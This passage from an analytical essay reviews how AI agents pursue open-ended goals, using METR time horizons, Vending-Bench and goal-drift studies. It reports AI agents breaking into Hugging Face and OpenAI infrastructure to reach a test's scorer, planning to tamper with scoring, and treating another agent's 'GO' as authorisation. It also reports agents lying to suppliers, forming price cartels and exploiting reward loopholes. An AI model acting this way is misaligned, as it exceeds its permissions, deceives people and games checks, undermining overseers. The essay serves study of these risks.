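|---|---|
| To reach the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
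| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The AI analysis classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In its account published the same day, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. Under either reading, most agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

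But some of their behaviour doesn't fit that description. A number of agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own attempts. One with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after other agents pressed it. An agent that cared only about its own flag would have had no reason to agree, unless it had already given up hope. Many had given up hope, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them for having seen the calculated flag. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose by the sacrifice.

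This looks a little like a model that cares about the reward of all its copies, but it could also be a simple habit of cooperating. OpenAI had trained agents to work together on some tasks and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. Either way, nobody had assigned these agents the goal of helping the group. This is the closest the incident comes to the first route, in which training on limited tasks leaves behind a wider goal.

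### Which kind of open-endedness was involved

Vague instructions don't explain the attack. METR's investigators found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task, and none that concluded it was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and others questioned whether the attack was ethical, but such doubts rarely stopped them.

The objective was not self-generated in the usual sense either, but agents did pass it to one another. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns behind the incident. In one case, an agent paused because it thought that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would do real harm. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An agent's goal can therefore come from a person, the agent itself,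 training or another agent. In the last case, the agent may mistake the goal for an instruction from someone with the right to give one.

The closest parallel to an unbounded goal is the factory agent that keeps recounting its million paperclips. The ExploitGym agents also already had a result and kept working to make sure it would be accepted. But they thought their flag would be rejected, so they seemed to have much to gain from more work, whereas the factory agent gains almost nothing from each recount.

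The earlier comparison of honest work with seizing power explains their behaviour better. An impossible task can't be done by permitted means, so an agent that cares only about its goal does better by breaking the rules if that gives it any chance of success. A finite but impossible task can therefore push an agent towards extreme measures.

METR also describes an agent that decided against interfering with the scoring program. It had planned to interfere just before submitting its answer, but it estimated that doing so would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%. It dropped the plan not out of scruples but because it already thought its flag was probably right and had little left to gain.

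### How people regained control

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the research model.

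The incident was a loss of control as Uuk and colleagues define it, because developers could not reliably predict or steer their systems. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes it, because people still had a clear way to regain control and used it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible, and one of the investigators calls it a major one in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

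The agents' limited goals probably made them easier to stop. Once a run ended, an agent had no further use for Hugging Face's servers, and some agents chose to end their own runs, which an agent trying to survive would not do. The agent that had organised much of the work on fooling the scorer seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no link to the software it had to attack, though it may have run out of budget. An agent with a lasting goal and the same access would have had good reason to secure that access before anyone noticed.

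But people were also slow to notice. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. None of the agents that METR studied tried to alert a person. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. That finding is less reassuring because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

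OpenAI had run these tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. It also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done.

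Training may have contributed too. During one training run that fed into the research model, OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. The company is now developing graders that reward a model for correctly recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the comparison above, an honest report that a task is impossible would then earn some marks. If it earned half the marks, an agent that cared only about its marks would break the rules only when it thought that doing so had more than a 50% chance of earning full marks. But the grader would have to identify impossible tasks correctly, or agents could earn half marks by giving up on hard ones. ExploitGym's developers accidentally included impossible tasks because it isn't always easy to tell whether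 a flaw can be exploited.

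## Which kinds of open-endedness do capability tests measure?

In ExploitGym, as in most capability evaluations, an agent attempts a task and a computer checks the result. METR's task time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, comes from tests of the same form. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share the chart of these time horizons online with the message that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Much knowledge work is open-ended in at least the first sense, since nobody has settled what would count as doing it well.

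### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. The calculation has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates.
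2. An AI agent attempts the same task several times (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's later tests).
3. METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. If the scorer gives a range of marks, METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieved.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results: *p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)). Here *t* is the task's length and *p* is the chance of success. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, and the fit finds the values of *h* and β that best match the results.
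5. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that an agent's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and an agent with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
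|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also isn't even on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

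The time horizon estimated for any one model is also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on LessWrong, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

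Human time is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the tasks soon became too easy for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a minimum of 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with those tasks.

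### Three questions for an eight-hour task

METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check whether an agent has met the success criteria. In one eight-hour task from Kwa and colleagues, the agent has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. It must rewrite parts of the program to run on a graphics processor, aim for a thirtyfold speedup and keep all the program's existing features.

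The task has an agreed measure of success, because a computer can time the new program and test its functions. The work ends when the program passes. METR chose the objective, and the agent chooses only subgoals, such as which function to rewrite first. The task is therefore not open-ended in any of the three senses, however long it would take a person.

Some of METR's tasks come closer to the boundary. In a 56-minute task, the agent converts data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from example files because the instructions don't state them. A careful agent can recover this missing information, as it can with the "benign" gaps in the LHAW experiments.

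Seven tasks in machine-learning research are closer to unbounded goals because they have a range of marks, so an agent could keep trying for a higher one until it ran out of time or computing budget. But METR records only whether the agent reached the pass mark, which is the average that people reached in about eight hours. An agent that stops at the pass mark gets the same result as one that works until the last minute, so the results don't show how agents treat a goal with no obvious stopping point.

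Short tasks can be open-ended too. The shop's agent might need ten minutes to make the front page nicer, and a person could give it an hour to do whatever it chooses. A goal that never ends may involve only short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up and work at the same time. By the same reasoning, an agent that answers customers' emails for ten years is repeating a five-minute task, so it could have a time horizon of only ten minutes.

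### Deciding whether a cheat counts

Clear criteria for a result can still leave open which methods are acceptable. The ExploitGym agents that calculated the flag could have passed the automatic check, although the instructions ruled out their method. METR deals with similar cases of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them and decide whether to change the score. In January 2026, METR changed or removed some tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scorers had errors or agents could easily cheat on them.

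These decisions can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks and the scorer passes 60, but 20 of the 60 used a shortcut that the reviewers dislike. With the earlier β of 0.86, and ignoring tasks of other lengths, the same attempts give three different horizons.

| What the reviewers do with the 20 attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 | 5 hours |
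| Leave them out | 40 of 80 | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60 of 100 | 12.8 hours |

None of these is obviously the agent's true capability. An agent that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the agent and counting it as a success may overrate it. Either way, the agent's tendency to cheat has affected a test that was meant to measure only what it can do.

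Like Simon's architect, the reviewers may face a question they hadn't considered at the start. When an agent uses an unforeseen shortcut, they have to decide whether it is allowed. A task that seemed fully specified when METR wrote it then turns out to have an unsettled criterion, although a narrower one than "make it nicer".

### Messy tasks and missing background

Kwa and colleagues' tasks were tidier than real work, so they tested how much this mattered. They rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novel problems and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones.

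If that pattern holds, messy tasks lag tidy ones by a fixed amount of time. For example, if the horizon on messy tasks were a quarter of the horizon on tidy ones and both doubled every seven months, messy tasks would always be 14 months behind.

The study is weaker evidence about underspecified tasks. Even a novel task with scarce resources and many surprises can have an exact test of success, and every task in this comparison had an automatic scorer. None resembled the architect's house, where the client hasn't yet decided what she wants. The results also stop in early 2025, and the gap may have widened since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore use them in training. It warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose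 answers are harder to check.

Tests and real work also differ in how much background knowledge they require, and the need for such knowledge is easy to mistake for vagueness. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same changes to METR's own software. Agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

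Suppose a software change takes a maintainer one hour and a contractor ten. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed 64% of the time based on the maintainer's time, but only 20% based on the contractor's. If the agent fails, its user might conclude that AI can't handle loosely worded requests, even though the request was clear to everyone who knew the software.

### Tests that people mark

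A test comes closer to measuring performance on underspecified tasks when a person replaces the automatic scorer. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. In the shop example, a repair to the checkout might pass all twelve tests but leave code that the next programmer can't follow. The owner could have asked for readable code in advance, so part of such a drop comes from requirements that nobody wrote down. Only the rest, if any, comes from standards that nobody had settled.

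In November 2026, METR added harder tasks of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

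In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. This task is underspecified in a way that the original tasks were not, because no simple rule separates a good evaluation from a poor one. METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a design could apparently clear the bar without being useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

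These tests add only the first kind of open-endedness, underspecified tasks. A model that designs an evaluation has to choose what to test, so it has more freedom than one that speeds up a trading program. But METR still asked for the evaluation, and the work ends when the model hands it in.

Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends in AI progress on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty must be that human judges' standards can change, whereas a computer applies the same pass mark every year. For example, researchers who have seen a hundred AI-designed evaluations may expect more from the next one.

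### The dispute over real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart is badly misleading because its tasks are so clear-cut. He says that tests a machine can mark favour such tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far less on real work than the chart suggests.

One of the original paper's main authors had conceded much of this in a note that METR published in January 2026. The author wrote that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, and that the tasks are better defined, less messy and need less background than real work. This is hard to fix, the author explained, because developers can also train on any task that a computer can mark, so METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do. The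 author still defends the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, a doubling every six to seven months, but not the exact horizon of any particular model.

OpenAI's figures partly support both sides. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

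METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons if each range is treated as a single length in its middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. Both are far below 16 hours, although the models and tasks differ. But the horizon doubled roughly every five months, no slower than the trend the January note defends.

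On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly rose, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. Naam similarly complains that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. But these rough estimates extend the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes, and the shortest tasks in the data take two hours. The January note describes this weakness. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so when an agent gets better at long tasks, the fit can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the agent hasn't got worse at short ones. OpenAI's figures are therefore better evidence that the chart greatly overstates what agents can do on real work than that their progress there is slow.

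Vagueness also does not explain the whole gap. Success on OpenAI's tasks ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Code is usually easier to check than monitoring, so we would expect the opposite order if vague criteria were the main obstacle.

### What a long horizon suggests about other goals

Long tasks may still be indirect evidence about unbounded and self-generated goals, although none of METR's tasks involves choosing a final goal. An agent that wanted to keep power for years would have to carry out long plans, notice mistakes and recover from them. Long tasks exercise these abilities, which would be useful whoever chose the goal and whether or not it had an end. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already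 tried.

Kwa and colleagues expect that an AI with a one-month horizon could learn the background of a job as a new employee does. They can't rule out that such an AI could cause catastrophic harm, even if it succeeded only half the time.

This argument is more useful when the horizon is short. An agent that usually fails at one-hour jobs is unlikely to carry out a complicated secret plan for a month, whatever its goals. A short horizon is less reassuring about harmful projects that consist of many small independent jobs, such as sending a million fraudulent emails. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. According to the January note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

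A long horizon shows that an agent might manage a long plan if it had one. It doesn't show whether the agent has such a plan, or that the plan would probably work. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and every step depends on the one before. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If the agent can try each step up to three times, the chance rises to about 26%.

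An agent that wants to maximise the shop's profit can usually try again after a failed advertisement. An agent trying to escape control may not get a second try, because a failure could alert people, so it needs much more than 50% reliability. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, and the January note estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

Very long tasks also bring back the question of who decides what counts as success. According to the January note, a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can do a three-year project with the feedback a human employee would get from a manager, or that it can do the job entirely by itself. The note says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. A manager can keep adding and correcting criteria as the project develops, as Simon's architect did with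 the client's house. Without a manager, the agent has to settle those criteria itself, yet the same three-year figure would describe both cases.

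## Have goals without a stopping point or self-set goals been tested?

METR's tasks all end, but some researchers have given AI agents goals with no stopping point, usually by having them run a simulated business and telling them to make money. Others have left language models running with no task to see what they would do. In both kinds of test, people set up the situation, so it takes some work to separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of its instructions.

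### A vending machine without a sales target

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, with a fee of $2 a day. The agent found suppliers with a search engine, ordered by email, set prices and told a helper program to fill the machine. Its score was its final net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock), which has no defined upper limit.

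Each run stopped after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The cap limited how long the agent could spend making money, but the goal was still unbounded because no amount of money would have completed it.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person, who had never seen the task, play for five hours. Some of their results were:

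| Player | Average net worth | Net worth in the worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Failures usually began with a small mistake. An agent read that a delivery would come on a certain day, assumed that morning that it had arrived, and told the helper to stock goods that weren't there yet. A person would have checked again later. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent decided that the business had collapsed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When it received automatic messages to continue its mission, it replied that there was no mission left to continue.

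Agents given an endless goal therefore didn't pursue it relentlessly, at least in early 2025. Lack of skill explains much of this, but one variation suggests it doesn't explain everything. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. A fixed fee doesn't change what an extra sale is worth, so an agent that maximised profit would work just as hard without one. This is only weak evidence, because there were just five runs and the results were very uneven.

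### A year to make as much as possible

Newer models seldom break down in this way. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its instructions tell the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and state that only the final balance counts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

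Several other groups have built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online shops, a supermarket and vending machines. It notes that these mainly score how much money an agent accumulates, whereas most long tests of agents add to the work needed to reach a defined goal.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the one-year limit applies to the agent's goal as well as to the run. This could make the agent behave worse. Suppose a customer asks for a £40 refund on 30 December, and paying it would keep a customer who will bring in £150 of profit next year. An agent judged on its balance on 31 December does better to refuse, while an agent whose goal is profit for as long as the shop exists does better to pay. But the agent with the deadline has no use for power that would be useful only in later years. A one-year test may therefore exaggerate how badly an agent with an endless goal would treat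 customers and understate its interest in lasting control.

### What agents did to earn more

Andon Labs also runs an "arena", where several agents operate vending machines at the same location and are scored separately. Pursuing money there has led to behaviour that looks more like power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Claude Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

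The plan to control a rival's supplies is better evidence of instrumental convergence than the balances are. An agent that gathers $15,000 because someone told it to gather dollars has adopted no instrumental goal. But the instructions don't mention controlling a competitor, which is useful only as a way to make money. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, directly tests whether models told to maximise something adopt instrumental goals along the way. The tester still supplies the maximising instruction, so a positive result shows what a model does with an unbounded goal, not whether it would ever have one of its own.

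The most recent comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, posted on 24 September 2026. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, asked for a discount to $1.00 and was refused. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

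The balances below come from runs with a single agent, while the conduct comes from those runs and the arena together.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, but didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
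| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and hid duplicate shipments, but didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The highest scorer never lied, so the goal didn't require lying. Five models are too few to show whether misconduct generally increases earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors, showed no deception or power-seeking that the company could find, and earned much less. It may have earned less because it behaved better, or simply because it was worse at finding cheap suppliers.

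### Prompt, role or disposition

The agent's instructions, under which nothing counts except the bank balance, explain part of this conduct. People discussing earlier runs online quote a stronger version that told the agent to "do whatever it takes". An employee given that instruction by a manager might also bend some rules. If the wording did change between tests, comparisons between models tested in different months are less reliable.

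The agent's role also matters, because the set-up resembles a business game. The agent plays "Charles Paxton", who manages a machine for Vendings and Stuff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, quotes Andon Labs as saying the model is "incredibly motivated to win" when put in a game. People who lie in board games aren't necessarily liars elsewhere, and a model might likewise lie to simulated suppliers but not to real ones.

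But neither the prompt nor the role can explain why models behave differently when both are the same. GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra didn't, and Opus 5.5 rejected the collusion that Opus 5 took part in every time. Training must have given these models different dispositions, at least for situations like this one. Comparing models under one prompt can't show whether those dispositions would persist under different instructions. Testers would have to keep the model the same and change the wording, for example by replacing "maximise your balance" with "make a reasonable profit", and then change the role in the same way. If Opus 5 still formed cartels when told only to make a reasonable profit, the prompt would be a poor explanation for its collusion.

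TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, and later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. This suggests that the agent had considered the rules. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in the arena games. TechRepublic treats this as a warning for companies, but the model may have considered the law and concluded that no real customer would pay the higher price.

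The lies to suppliers are weak evidence of how the same models would treat real suppliers, because the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says that models have gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to having a good grasp of their situation. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects people to read the record, or worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

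### Real shops

Tests in real businesses remove some of this doubt. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to "generate profits", a weaker goal than maximising them, because one dollar of profit would be enough. The agent lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A later agent at the Wall Street Journal began with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

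These agents failed in a way that the power-seeking argument doesn't predict. An agent that cared only about profit would have refused the discounts, but these gave in to customers who were pleasant or persistent. Training models to help people may make them less likely to put profit ahead of the person they are talking to. In 2026, though, simulated suppliers and customers often got nothing from the agents they talked to, so the agents in the real shops may have been lenient more because they ran on older models than because the shops were real.

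Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, which is built on Claude. Observer reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Without any sales, the $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent. The shop is much closer to a test of a goal without a stopping point than a simulated year is, because the lease sets no end date for Luna's goal of making the shop do well. The founders say they monitor every interaction, which is sensible, but it means the shop can't show what an agent would do unmonitored.

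### Whether agents keep the goal they were given

An endless goal is dangerous only if the agent keeps it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents trading simulated stocks kept their goals. They gave each agent a goal and then put it in situations where a different goal called for incompatible trades, over records of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). They define goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own.

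All the agents drifted more when the work required them to adapt over a long time and when the researchers applied adversarial pressure. Some kept to their goals much better than others. *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* (2026) is a follow-up that built on the same code.

The second kind of drift, in which a means replaces the end it was meant to serve, could turn a limited job into an unlimited one. Suppose the owner wants the shop's agent to stock only coats made of recycled wool, but first asks it to raise £2,000 by selling the old stock at the best prices it can get. The agent spends weeks choosing whatever brings in the most cash. If it keeps choosing that way after raising the £2,000, it has begun to pursue money for its own sake, although nobody told it to and it never decided to.

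Arike and colleagues found evidence for a simpler explanation than a change in the agent's goals. The longer the record of its own actions, the more likely an agent was to continue the pattern in it. On that account, the shop's agent might sell for cash mainly because its last two hundred decisions were sales for cash, and the habit might vanish if researchers deleted the record and restated the goal. This matters for any test of persistence, since an agent that keeps going for days may be pursuing a goal or only repeating its past actions.

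Length alone doesn't explain every failure. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling when their memory filled up and found almost no correlation (0.17). On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

### Models left without a task

Nobody assigned a goal at all in the experiments of Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*. He built a loop that kept a model running, gave it a lasting memory and fed its own output back to it, and then supplied no task. He made 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The models' behaviour fell into three patterns:

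- carrying out projects that took many cycles of the loop
- investigating their own thinking by methodical experiments
- theorising about their own nature, with each theory building on the last

The first pattern shows that models can set themselves projects without being told to propose one. In the earlier experiment, where a small model wrote calculators and leap year checkers, the prompt included that instruction. The other two patterns are harder to classify. A model that theorises about its own nature has no clear test of success and no obvious stopping point, so its activity is open-ended in every sense. But an activity can continue indefinitely without the agent having a goal that makes it want to continue. In Szeider's design the loop kept the model going, and the experiment did not show whether the model would have given anything up to continue.

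He found that the patterns depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run. If that is right, the patterns reflect stable dispositions and not just the set-up. But the sample is small. If the 18 runs were split evenly among the six models, each model had three. A model that picked one of the three patterns at random each time would have a 1 in 9 chance of picking the same one in all three runs, and the chance that at least two of six such models would do so is about 14%. The result is suggestive, and a few more runs for each model would make it much stronger.

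The set-up probably shaped the content too, since a model that reads mostly its own earlier output is likely to write about itself. The same models might choose quite different projects if they were given a folder of photographs, or a live shop and no instructions. Szeider also had the models assess the behaviour, and they showed stable but conflicting biases when they judged themselves and each other. A model's judgement of what another model was trying to do is therefore likely to depend on which model is judging.

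Szeider presents his results as a baseline for what deployed agents may do when a task is ambiguous or an error interrupts it. One *Vending-Bench* run suggests how that might look. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly concluded that its business had failed, and automatic messages kept telling it to continue. Some 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to write a screenplay about a vending machine. It then began a story about itself, noticed while telling it that a delivery had arrived, and went back to selling snacks. The model had a role, a goal and steady reminders, so it wasn't freely choosing a goal either, but the run does show an agent turning to activities of its own when it thinks its assigned one is over.

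### An unbounded goal that nobody assigned

The business simulations test unbounded goals that people assign. Szeider's runs test goals that models choose for themselves but don't check whether those goals have a stopping point. Neither tests the case that worries Carlsmith most, in which training on ordinary work leaves a model with an unbounded goal that nobody assigned.

Some experiments come close to testing such goals. The tree-cutting agent acquired a strategy with no stopping point, but it was a simple system in a simple world. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, in four games with hidden loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes for more reward although nobody had told them to, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure whether they would stop seeking reward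 at some point. The agents of Arike and colleagues could acquire a goal during a run, but a habit that lasts only as long as the record of that run is weaker than a goal that a model carries into every job.

A proper test would have to create the goal without mentioning it. Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of small shop jobs, each with a clear end, and arrange that every job done well also brings the shop more clicks. The model could learn to want the jobs done or learn to want clicks, because both earn the same reward. The researchers would then need several things:

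1. A second model, trained on the same jobs but with clicks that go up and down regardless of how well it does them. If only the first model later chases clicks, the training caused it.
2. An assigned job that ends early. The agent might translate ten pages in an hour and have seven hours, £500 and full access to the shop left over.
3. Permission to stop. *Vending-Bench* automatically tells an agent to continue whenever it doesn't use a tool, so it can't show whether an agent would stop of its own accord.
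4. A fresh record and a plain prompt, with no talk of winning or maximising, so that neither old habits nor a suggested role could explain what happens next.
5. A price for continuing that the researchers can vary, along with the number of clicks on offer.

The last item is what would separate an unbounded goal from a mild preference. Imagine that the agent can get extra clicks only by giving up marks, out of 100, on its next assigned job. These invented figures show two agents that would look identical if the researchers offered only the smallest prize:

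| Extra clicks on offer | Marks the first agent gives up | Marks the second agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 60 |

The first agent may always prefer more clicks, but extra clicks soon add little value for it, like the coats that were each worth half as much as the last. The second agent is the worrying one, because the test would show that it will sacrifice a lot for more clicks at any scale the researchers could offer. The test couldn't prove that the agent's goal has no limit, as the limit might be a billion clicks.

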